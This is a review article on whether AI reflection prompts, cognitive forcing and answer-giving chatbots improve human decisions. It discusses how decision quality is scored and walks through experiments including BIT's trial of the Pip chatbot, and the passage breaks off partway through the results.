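# Do AI Prompts to Reflect Improve Human Decisions?

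## What a reflection prompt is and how a decision is scored

Some AI assistants ask users to reconsider, explain their reasons or look at an alternative instead of answering their question, and leave the choice to them. Researchers in human–computer interaction, psychology and behavioural science have recently run controlled experiments to test whether this improves people's decisions.

One such experiment, by Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, includes an exchange about a rule that would make people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. A participant mildly in favour told the chatbot that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. The chatbot neither agreed nor disagreed, but asked what the process would look like for someone trying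 to stay eligible. The participant admitted to having no good idea and said the position was sound only "in an abstract space". Later, the participant remarked that health is the great source of wealth, and the chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle of contributing in return for help. The participant had to think about this and found the matter "somewhat circular", since nobody can work without health. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the rule, the participant's rating was 5 before and after the chat, and 4 after a group discussion that followed.

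Nobody can tell from this whether a 4 is a better answer than a 5. That causes much of the difficulty in this field, so the scoring of decisions needs as much explanation as the chatbots do.

### The terms

A reflection prompt is a message that asks a person to reconsider, elaborate or look at alternatives before deciding, without giving the answer. One example, from the Behavioural Insights Team's online experiment *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), is "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" A prompt need not come from a chatbot. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) built a screen for clinicians who treat chronic back pain. It shows questions beside a program's treatment forecasts, including whether the forecast changes the clinician's initial judgement, and why.

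A reflective agent is a chatbot instructed to ask reflection prompts in conversation and not to recommend a choice. Li and colleagues told theirs not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to keep each reply to two or three sentences. BIT told its agent to concentrate on "how to think, not what to think". *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for people facing decisions such as moving country or having a child. When asked for a recommendation, it replies that it cannot give advice. The agents differ in what they can add to the conversation. Li's could raise one opposing consideration, while Reflecti-Mate's instructions for follow-up questions rule out new perspectives. BIT's could name common decision-making traps, and telling someone which trap they are falling into comes fairly close to giving them an answer.

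An answer-giving assistant is a chatbot that recommends a choice or states the answer. Written questions are the same reflection questions on a fixed form, with no reply from a person or chatbot.

Cognitive forcing differs from a reflection prompt. It adds an interface step that makes people think before they can accept AI advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. They still receive the advice afterwards. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, point out that such steps create the conditions for people to reason but do not engage with their reasoning.

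When an AI does give advice, overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

Breadth is how many different kinds of consideration a person takes into account, and depth is how far the person elaborates each of them. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) count both with a coding scheme called PROBE. One participant, who was deciding whether to rent or buy a house, said that the housing market is very expensive, which is a thought without elaboration. The same participant elaborated another thought, saying that renting is hard because the family has pets, which many landlords refuse, while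 an owner has no such problem. A person who wrote ten sentences like that about pets would show plenty of depth but hardly any breadth.

### Why a question might help

The usual argument for reflection prompts rests on dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularised. The theory holds that people judge in a fast, intuitive way (System 1) and a slower, effortful way (System 2), and that they often accept the intuitive answer, which comes first, without checking it. BIT's taxi question shows the kind of mistake that checking would catch. An accurate app reports that 15% of drivers arrive late at the airport by the motorway and 11% by a route through an industrial area. The driver takes the industrial route and gets stuck behind a truck, and the passenger misses the flight. Asked which route to take next time, the quick response is to switch. But one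 bad trip does not change the percentages, and designers of reflection prompts hope that a well-placed question will make people notice this. The theory is a looser guide than it looks, partly because nobody observes either system directly. Tarvirdians and colleagues count emotional, intuitive and analytical words in what Reflecti-Mate's users write, but warn that these words are not direct evidence of either system. Fast judgements can also draw on real experience, and people can use slow thinking to defend their fast answer. People also differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a personality trait called need for cognition that is measured by questionnaire.

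### Five ways to score a decision

Decision quality is how good a choice is by a stated standard. The experiments use five kinds of standard, and a prompt that improves decisions on one may have no effect on another.

The simplest way to score a decision is to compare it with a correct answer. BIT asked people to estimate the number of births in the United States each day, which is about 9,900. Tian and colleagues had people predict house prices and measured their accuracy. This kind of score leaves little room for dispute, and it lets researchers measure overreliance and underreliance, since they know which advice was wrong. But it does not show that the person judged well. If an AI is right nine times in ten, a user who copies its answers without reading them will also be right nine times in ten. Raees and Papangelis make this objection to agreement as a measure, arguing that following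 an accurate system is mere compliance unless the person can tell its good advice from its bad. Fischer and colleagues object that accuracy leaves out the process, such as whether the person considered any alternative. Accuracy also can't be used to score the decisions that reflective agents mostly help with, like whether to leave a job or have a child, because they have no known correct answer.

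Other experiments measure the size of a bias, meaning how far a detail that should make no difference changes what people choose. BIT's test of the sunk cost fallacy, the habit of letting money that is already gone sway a choice about the future, works as follows. Participants imagine that they have booked a hotel room for their club's annual meeting, and that the local library then offers a better room free. Half of them read that they have paid a $300 fee, which they cannot get back. The other half read that they have paid a $30 deposit and owe $270 on the day. The library is the better choice in both versions, so the hotel is the worse option, and the calculation is:

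bias = share choosing the worse option in version A − share choosing the worse option in version B

Here version A has the $300 fee. Researchers calculate this gap for each arm, or group of participants who receive the same kind of help, and then compare the gaps.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that without help 50% of people keep the hotel in the $300 version and 20% keep it in the $30 version. The bias is 30 percentage points. If the shares with a reflective agent are 40% and 20%, the bias is 20 points, so the agent has reduced it by 10. If the shares with the agent are instead 50% and 30%, the bias has also fallen by 10 points, but nobody has chosen better, and more people have chosen worse in the $30 version.

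By BIT's regression estimates, people with the reflective agent kept the hotel about 7 percentage points more often than people without AI in the $30 version, and about equally often in the $300 version. The gap between the two versions was therefore about 6 points smaller with the agent. That change is small enough to be due to chance, and none of it came from better choices. Because the gap can shrink this way, a bias score should be reported with the two shares it compares.

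This measure has other limits. Each participant sees only one version, so the gap shows bias in the group but not which individuals were biased. Help can also reduce a bias only if people show it without help. For example, BIT added a poor third offer to a pair of magazine subscriptions, a well-known way to make the more expensive one look attractive, but people without AI did not choose the more expensive one more often.

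Where neither option is better, researchers can still check consistency, meaning whether people treat similar cases alike. BIT used two trolley problems in which one death would save five people. In one, Denise can switch a runaway train to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, Frank can push a man off a bridge into the train's path. People approve of the switch far more often than the push, and BIT reads a smaller difference between the two as more consistent decision-making. Researchers can use this measure without deciding which answer is right, so people can be consistent and still be wrong both times. But researchers do have to assume that the cases are alike, and BIT notes that in Kantian ethics they are not, because Frank would be using the man as a means. For anyone who accepts that distinction, it is consistent to approve of Denise's action and not Frank's, and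 an agent that narrows the difference has made people's thinking cruder.

Later behaviour and regret are probably the measures closest to what most people mean by a good decision, but few experiments collect them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the trial that comes nearest. Young adults spent four days reflecting on their career plans, either with an agent or on a form, and answered questionnaires about their commitment and doubts just afterwards and a month later. The questionnaires recorded how people felt about their plans, not what they did later. BIT tested for a related effect called carry-over, which is an effect that persists on new decisions after the AI has been removed. It took the chatbots away and gave everyone new choices about a gym membership and a cinema ticket.

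Scoring decisions by their later outcomes also has weaknesses. Some participants are missing from the follow-up. The larger career study assigned 138 people to the agent, but its one-month analysis includes only 89 of them. Outcomes also depend on luck, and judging the taxi driver's route by the missed flight is the error that BIT's question tests for. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. More doubt about a career plan may mean that the programme failed, or that the plan was poor and the person has begun to see it.

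The remaining approach scores the thinking that led to a choice rather than the choice itself. Reflecti-Mate classifies each thought a user writes as internal (feelings and values), external (facts, constraints, other people) or experiential (what happened before). Each thought counts 1, plus 1 for every elaboration the user adds to it, and the agent totals the counts for each kind. For example, a user thinking of moving abroad might mention three feelings, give two reasons for one of them, mention the cost of rent, and say nothing about past experience. The totals would be 5, 1 and 0, so the agent would ask about experience when it next broadened the conversation. Li and colleagues instead used a language model to rate each message in the later group discussions on seven dimensions, including how well people justified their demands and how they treated counterarguments. They did not count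 a change of opinion as either good or bad.

Measures like these can show that a prompt changed how people think, but people can reflect broadly and deeply and still make a bad choice. Narrow reflection is also not always a fault. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026), in *Why This and Not That?*, stopped a reflective agent at 232 moments when it would have steered users towards a neglected topic, and asked the users why they had focused as they had. In 27.6% of cases, users had deliberately focused on what they judged most important.

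Asking people to rate their own thinking is easier but less reliable. The 40 participants in Tarvirdians and colleagues' 2025 study rated both the breadth and depth of their unaided reflections at about 4 out of 5, although about 80% of the participants had elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts.

### What a trial compares

A score means little without a comparison arm, and the choice of that arm determines which question a trial can answer.

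Comparing a reflective agent with no help shows whether the agent is useful, but not why, because the agent adds questions, conversation and extra time together. BIT's participants typically took about six minutes without AI and nearly ten with the reflective agent. To account for the extra time, Li and colleagues had their no-reflection group watch an unrelated seven-minute video.

Comparing a reflection prompt with an answer-giving assistant shows whether an AI should ask or tell. BIT's design isolates this well. In two of its arms, participants had to send the chatbot at least one message before they could answer. The arms differed only in the chatbot's instructions, which let it give its best guess in one arm and directed it to guide reflection in the other.

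Comparing AI reflection prompts with written questions shows whether the AI adds anything beyond the questions. In Li and colleagues' trial, both reflecting arms had the same three questions and the same seven minutes, but only one had a chatbot. In the career trial, people wrote about 1,400 words each whichever format they used, so the amount of writing cannot explain a difference between the formats. This comparison also matters most in practice, because a form costs almost nothing to run.

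An agent may be better than no help but worse than an assistant that gives answers, or only as good as written questions on paper. Neither trial alone can make all of these comparisons, because BIT did not test written questions and Li and colleagues did not test an answer-giving assistant. *Thinking Assistants* (Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni, 2023) used a different set of comparisons. With 80 participants, it compared an assistant that combined reflection questions with expert knowledge against chatbots that only asked questions, only gave advice, or did neither.

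All these comparisons depend on random assignment, in which chance decides which arm each participant joins, so the arms start out alike on average. If more people leave one arm than another, which is called differential dropout, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would seldom produce one as large.

The studies report the size of a difference in one of two units. Cohen's d is the difference between two arms' averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within an arm. Li and colleagues' d of 0.31 for discussion quality, comparing the agent with no reflection, means that about 62% of the groups with the agent scored above the median group without it. A standardised beta is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome changes when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other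 predictors stay the same. The career trial's betas, comparing the agent with the form, include −.07 for commitment-making and .04 for career doubt. The two units are not directly comparable. If the arms are equal in size and the analyst has also standardised the arm variable, a beta is only about half the corresponding d.

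## The view that making people think improves their judgement

Researchers who favour reflection prompts usually start from the premise that people mostly skim AI advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely weigh each recommendation on its merits and instead go by a general impression of the AI's competence. Explanations were meant to help users notice bad reasoning, but checking reasons takes effort, and in some studies people trusted an AI more simply because it gave explanations. Steven Shaw of the Wharton School similarly says in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that people often let AI structure their thoughts and decisions as well as supply them with information. If this is right, better advice won't do much for users who skim it, and an assistant has to get them thinking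 first.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and questions whether the AI should recommend anything. In the proposed approach, which Miller calls evaluative AI, the program may help rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects pneumonia, for instance, would ask what in the patient's record supports or counts against it, and could then ask the same about bronchitis.

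Fischer and colleagues make the related point that an explanation runs backwards, from the AI's result to the data behind it, while a person making a decision has to reason forwards, from the facts of the case to the options and their consequences. A question leaves that reasoning to the person. It can also bring out an assumption the person hadn't noticed making, and someone who can state the reasons for a decision is better able to answer for it later. Fischer and colleagues add that the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much.

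This view is right only if people skim AI advice and choose better once they stop skimming. There is good evidence for the first claim. Psychologists began testing the second long before people had chatbots.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, started from an idea they credit to Francis Bacon, that people go wrong because they fail to consider possibilities at odds with their beliefs. They ran two experiments, with 150 participants according to a library abstract. One looked at how people take in new evidence on a social issue, which they tend to accept if it suits their existing view. The other looked at how people test an impression of someone's personality. For example, a person who expects a stranger to be outgoing may ask only questions that an outgoing person would answer well.

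In both experiments, some participants were led to consider the opposite, either by explicit instructions or by materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected the bias more than the appeal to fairness did. People who already feel fair can agree to be fair and carry on as before, whereas considering the opposite gives them a specific task. This suggests that "what would make this wrong?" is a stronger reflection prompt than "think carefully".

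Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found something similar with anchoring, the tendency for a number that people have just seen, such as the asking price of a house, to pull their own estimates towards it. They argue that an anchor makes knowledge that fits it easier to recall, so listing reasons against the anchor should help people recall knowledge that doesn't fit. In a real-world setting with experts, listing such reasons reduced the anchor's effect.

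These experiments measured bias, which can shrink without anyone choosing better, as BIT's hotel example showed. A test with correct answers is therefore more informative about judgement.

### Why a second guess can help

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. The students didn't know they would have to do this twice. 51 of them then simply estimated every date again. The other 50 had their first estimates in front of them and followed four steps: assume the first estimate is wrong, think of a few reasons why, work out whether those reasons make it too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each student's two estimates and checked whether the average was closer to the true date than the first estimate.

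Averaging two guesses can help even if the second is no better than the first. Suppose the true value is 100 and someone guesses 80 and then 130. The guesses miss by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, misses by only 5 because the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and largely cancel. If the guesses are 120 and 140, both are too high, so the errors don't cancel. Their average, 130, misses by 30, which is no better than picking one of the two guesses at random and worse than keeping the first.

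Write e₁ and e₂ for the errors of the two guesses, each being the guess minus the truth. Then:

error of the average = (e₁ + e₂) / 2

If two guesses have errors e₁ and e₂, their average has error (e₁ + e₂)/2, which is smaller in size than e₁ whenever e₂ lies between e₁ and −3e₁. For example, if the true value is 100 and the first guess is 120, averaging helps when the second guess is between 40 and 120. So the second guess can be almost three times as far from the true value as the first and still help, provided it errs in the opposite direction. If it errs in the same direction, it has to be closer than the first. A prompt therefore has to make the second guess wrong in a different way from the first, and asking people why they might be mistaken is a plausible way to do that.

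The four steps made students' two guesses more likely to fall on opposite sides of the true date, which happened 13.6% of the time with the steps and 7.9% without them. Averaging the two guesses reduced error by 4.1% with the steps and by 0.3% without. Unlike the other group, the students given the steps also knew that only the better of their two guesses would count towards a prize, which encourages bold second guesses. Herzog and Hertwig therefore gave another 50 people the same reward without the steps, and averaging reduced their error by only 0.7%.

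*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) recommends putting that question to people and chatbots alike, and cites this result as an improvement of about an order of magnitude. That is true of the ratio between 4.1% and 0.3%, but the students' first estimates typically missed by about 130 years, so a 4% gain is worth about five years. Twelve of the 50 students did worse with the averaged estimate than with their first. Averaging a student's first estimate with that of a randomly chosen fellow student reduced error by 7.1%, so asking someone else is probably better when possible.

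Herzog and Hertwig's study is good evidence for averaging two guesses, but much weaker evidence that people's second guesses are better than their first. The second estimates after the four steps were only about 4.5 years closer to the truth than the first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The reliable gain came from averaging. A chatbot that asks people to reconsider normally accepts the new answer and discards the old one, so it loses that gain. Yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to leave a job, can't be averaged at all.

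Even the role of the four steps is in dispute. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median gain over the 40 questions. A student who gives the same date twice on more than half of the questions has a median gain of zero, however much the other answers improve, and students who simply guess again have little reason to change their answers. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data with measures that do not depend on how often people repeat an answer, and the difference between the groups disappeared. They suggest that people may sense when they can't improve on a first answer, and conclude that nobody needs special instructions to gain from averaging. So averaging two of one's own guesses probably helps a little, with or without the four steps.

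### The first experiment with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues brought cognitive forcing into AI research from medicine, where it takes the form of checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements to explicitly rule out an alternative. The medical evidence was already mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of ophthalmologists' views on anchoring and AI support, cites a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014) that found forcing strategies ineffective at reducing bias in diagnostic reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues drew on other studies, in which using these strategies at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

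The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI offered suggestions with reasons. It picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time, and otherwise recommended replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

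Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing designs. In the first, participants chose an answer on their own, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The study compared these designs with no AI and with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation straight away, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Each participant used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, and the advice was wrong on three of the twelve. The analysis covers 199 of the 260 people recruited. It excludes 49 who repeatedly chose to remove ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who saw only designs that the paper does not report.

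| Share of questions | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the advice was bad, forcing worked as intended on the choice of which ingredient to remove. Overreliance fell from 64% to 48%, and correct choices rose from 8% to 27%. On the stricter measure, which counts both choices, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even with forcing, people who received bad advice did much worse than people who had no AI, 49% of whom chose the right ingredient on the same questions.

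Across all the questions, cognitive forcing made no detectable difference to performance, although Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that it would help. People chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without, and got both choices right 33% of the time with it and 35% without.

Forcing raised overall accuracy by about one point because people lost nearly as much on good advice as they gained on bad. The AI's advice was good on three-quarters of the questions, so accuracy on those questions can be worked out from the table. Without forcing, people must have chosen the right ingredient about 72% of the time when the AI was right, since three-quarters of 72 plus a quarter of 8 (the figure for bad advice) makes the overall 56. With forcing, the same calculation gives about 67%. Forcing therefore gained about 19 points on the quarter of questions with bad advice and lost about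 5 points on the three-quarters with good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) also describes the experiment as reducing reliance on both wrong and right predictions.

Someone who had copied the AI's ingredient every time would have been right on 75% of the questions, well above the score of any group in the experiment. Participants lost accuracy by relying on the AI too little as well as too much, and forcing addresses only overreliance. The nutrition task is also low-stakes and easy to get help with, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge when they call for tests in other settings.

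### Who liked it and who gained

The experiment is also well known for finding that people dislike the designs that help them most, but the evidence for this is thinner than the paper's abstract suggests. On a five-point scale, participants rated the systems with forcing as more complex than those without (2.95 against 2.64), a statistically significant difference. They were also slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was statistically significant. They didn't find the task any harder. The stronger evidence is a correlation: the more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did on the questions where its advice was wrong. That fits the claim that comfortable help makes people careless, but it also fits a simpler account, in which people who copied the AI found it pleasant to use and could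 not tell that it had misled them.

The result that later papers cite most concerns need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questionnaire items and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) cites the finding as a reason to treat them differently.

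The figures give less reason than the warning implies to think that people high in need for cognition benefit more. Finding a statistically significant change in one group but not the other does not show that the two changes differ. On the easier measure, removing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, the high group gained 21 points and the low group 17, and both gains were significant. Overreliance on that measure fell by about a quarter in each group, from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group. The high group started out copying more of the AI's wrong ingredients, partly because the low group made more mistakes of its own. Neither group did better on the questions overall.

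People high in need for cognition, who supposedly enjoy mental effort, trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones. Other participants rated both about the same.

### Tests since then

Miller's evaluative AI has done better on accuracy. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version that scores how far each piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with it than with an AI that gave recommendations or one that gave only explanations. They also relied less on the AI, though underreliance rose slightly. According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a further study of Miller's proposal, people using evaluative AI took no longer over their decisions. The gain in accuracy is probably the best result the view has, but it may come from the extra evidence people saw, from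 extra thought, or from both.

Evidence from partial explanations gives this view less support. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people a suggested answer with a full explanation, part of one, or none, so that those with part of one would have to work out the rest. In one study 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) review this work in *AI Watchdog* and report that partial solutions did so only in comparison with no explanation, and that showing the complete solution reduced it more. If the benefit came from making people think, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones.

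In a psychiatry study in *Scientific Reports*, Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs with 373 people who were judging the risk of violence with AI recommendations that introduced a bias. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, the designs failed to reduce that bias, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

A null result with 373 people leaves room for a small benefit, but it is a serious problem for the view, because psychiatric emergencies are the kind of high-stakes decision for which people usually recommend forcing. The difference between the two tasks may explain the result. In the nutrition experiment, anyone who looked properly at the picture could see the rice or potatoes that the AI had missed. A bias in recommendations about patients shows up only over many cases, so a person who pauses over one case has nothing to compare it with. Thinking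 harder helps people find an error only if they can see, or already know, what they need to find it.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reports an earlier experiment on similar decisions, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call the police in mental-health emergencies. Both groups followed a biased AI when it recommended an action, but their decisions remained unbiased when it only flagged a risk of violence and left the action to them. This gives some support to Miller and to Fischer and colleagues, who want the AI to stop short of a recommendation, but none to designs that give the full recommendation after a delay.

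Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings against chatbots that steer users towards particular choices. They assigned 150 people to a group without protection or to one of four versions of a warning system. People without protection followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Warnings that appeared at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When the same warnings also required a written response, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence that writing a response did harm, but it had no detectable benefit.

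### The reply that the dose was wrong

Defenders of forcing can answer that these failures involve particular designs given to everyone alike, and that the right amount of thinking depends on the person and the task. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where a model predicts that it will substantially improve the decision, taking into account the AI's uncertainty and the user's need for cognition. Fischer and colleagues would also adapt their questions to people's decision-making styles, attitudes to risk and available time. The six spine clinicians they interviewed found that most of the questions covered what they already considered, which gives some reason to adapt them.

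On the nutrition figures, whether forcing helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses 5 when it is right, it improves results overall only when the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time (19 × 0.21 ≈ 5 × 0.79). With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, forcing would lose 2.6 points on average. This calculation is rough, because the 5-point loss is uncertain and people would presumably treat a better AI differently. But it suggests that forcing becomes harder to justify as AI advice improves, unless designers can reduce the loss on good advice.

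Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people check advice when the benefit is worth the effort, which suggests that the task should matter. Forcing makes people spend effort they would otherwise save. In their five studies, with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In some tasks, then, an assistant may do more good by making an answer easy to check than by making people work before they see it.

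The setting matters too. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that professionals in healthcare or law may accept the extra effort, while ordinary consumers tend to abandon systems that demand it. *Who Does What* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, also concludes that the right approach varies with context, and adds that in some studies forcing people to think made them defer to the AI more.

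Buçinca and colleagues suggested that people low in need for cognition might benefit from stricter forcing and would tolerate it, since they hadn't disliked the mild kind. The psychiatric study is evidence against this, because its three designs helped those people least. An even stricter design might have worked, but one could say that after any failure. To test whether there is a right amount of forcing, researchers would need to say beforehand who should benefit, on which task and from how much forcing, and then compare a system that adapts with one that treats everyone the same.

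An adaptive system also needs a way to determine when to step in. If it can detect that its advice on a question is probably wrong, it could show users that instead of making them think. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. This gives defenders of forcing a reason to prefer making people think, though the experiment did not test forcing that switched on only when the AI was unsure.

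## The view that a good answer helps more than a good question

In the nutrition experiment, making people think first made them less accurate whenever the AI's suggestion was right. The case for assistants that give answers starts from this result. If an AI has the better option but asks a question instead of giving it, users must work it out themselves and may get it wrong. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together needs the answer, and a question about their assumptions only delays it.

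### What withholding an answer costs

The cost depends on how often the AI is right and how well people use what it gives them. Let p be the share of questions the AI gets right, a the share people get right when the AI is right, and c the share they get right when it is wrong. Then:

accuracy with answers = p × a + (1 − p) × c

With the nutrition experiment's figures (p = 0.75, a = 0.72 and c = 0.08), this comes to 56%, against 42% without AI. An assistant that only asked questions would have had to raise accuracy by 14 points to do as well. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, and people had used it in the same way, accuracy with answers would have been 69%, and questions would have had to add 27 points. These are rough figures from one task, but they show why the argument gets stronger as models improve. The argument fails if the AI is right less than about 53% of the time, because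 with those values of a and c people would then do better on their own.

The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes forecasts that became less accurate when human judgement was added to the AI's. "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases," says Csaszar, who worked on the research. If that were true everywhere, the best assistant would make the decision itself, which may be further than supporters of this view want to go. But people have the right to choose their club's meeting room or their own career, so for most decisions the practical question is still whether an AI should ask or answer.

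### An experiment with a chatbot called Pip

BIT ran the most direct test of this on its own online platform between 4 and 14 August 2025. It analysed the answers of 3,793 adults in the UK and US, after removing the fastest 5% of participants in each arm. More than half had never used a large language model. They worked through the hotel, taxi, births, magazine and trolley scenarios. The chatbot, Pip, ran on Gemini Flash 2.5, one of Google's smaller models, and its instructions included the full text of each scenario.

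People were randomly assigned to one of four arms. One arm had no AI. In the "Click" arm, people could choose to open a chat with Pip below the question. The chat was compulsory in the other two arms, where Pip gave answers ("Shown") or asked questions ("Reflective").

BIT describes the "Shown" arm in two ways. In the summary, people saw AI advice by default, but in the methods pages, they had to send Pip a message before they could answer. BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) supports the second description and adds that the box already contained the message "Can you help me with this question?", so one click was enough. Under either description, everyone in the arm saw an answer whether or not they wanted one. The reflective arm had the same ready-made message, so many people there probably asked for help and got a question back.

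BIT's charts focus on the difference between the two versions of each scenario. The table below gives approximate results for each version, calculated from BIT's regression estimates. Far more people dropped out of the two compulsory-chat arms than out of the arm without AI, so all these comparisons are less certain than the sample size suggests.

| Scenario and measure | Version | No AI | Answers | Reflection |
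|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel: kept the worse room | $30 paid | 23% | 16% | 30% |
| | $300 paid | 52% | 32% | 53% |
| Taxi: chose the less reliable route | Last trip went well | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| | Missed flight | 65% | 31% | 66% |
| Births per day: median estimate (truth 9,900) | Saw the number 100 | 590 | 8,800 | 300 |
| | Saw the number 50,000 | 24,200 | 9,700 | 19,900 |
| Magazine: chose the cheap subscription | Two offers | 78% | 85% | 81% |
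| | Three offers | 68% | 55% | 64% |
| Trolley: approved of the act | Switching the train | 85% | 88% | 83% |
| | Pushing the man | 14% | 21% | 27% |

BIT's regression table labels the two taxi versions the opposite way round from its text. The figures here follow the text.

### Where answers won

In the hotel scenario, the sunk cost effect was 29 percentage points without AI and 16 with answers. Pip had told people that the library was the better option regardless of what they had already paid, and they chose the worse room less often in both versions. With the reflective agent, the effect fell only to 24 points, a drop that could be due to chance and did not come from better choices.

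Answers helped even more with outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Without AI, people were 32 points more likely to choose the less reliable route after a missed flight than after a smooth trip. With answers, the difference was 10 points, and the share choosing that route after a missed flight fell by more than half. With reflection, the difference was 25 points, again too close to the no-AI figure to rule out chance. As in the hotel scenario, reflection narrowed the gap only because more people chose the less reliable route after a smooth trip.

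A possible reason is that a question that gives no information can make people doubt a right answer as easily as a wrong one. BIT's instructions suggested that Pip ask "What if you looked at this from the opposite perspective?" That question would lead someone who has correctly decided to move the meeting to the library to consider the hotel. "Consider the opposite" works best for people who are wrong, but a chatbot that doesn't tell people whether they are wrong has to ask everyone.

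In the births test, raising the number people saw first from 100 to 50,000 moved the median estimate by about 24,000 when they had no AI. When the AI gave answers, the shift was about 2,000, or under 1,000 in the regression that adjusts for age, income and other characteristics. When the AI prompted people to reflect, the shift was nearly 20,000. Among people who saw 100, those prompted to reflect gave estimates even further below the truth than those without AI.

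People can get close to this statistic by reasoning, so the test is less unfair to the reflective agent than it looks. About 340 million people live in the United States, and if each lives for about 80 years, the country needs roughly 4.25 million births a year to keep its population steady, or about 11,600 a day. That is within 20% of the right answer. Pip's instructions also included a question about breaking a problem into smaller pieces, which could have led people to this method, but the estimates suggest that few found it.

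The "Click" arm shows that making a good answer available isn't enough. People who could choose whether to open the chat showed about the same outcome bias as people without AI (26 points against 32), and their births estimates still shifted by about 9,600. BIT points out that many of them may never have seen Pip's advice.

### Advice that argued for a bad choice

In the magazine test, people did worse with AI answers than without AI. Without AI, adding a print-only subscription at the same price as the full package reduced the share choosing the cheap online subscription by about 10 points. With AI answers, it reduced the share by 30 points, from 85% to 55%.

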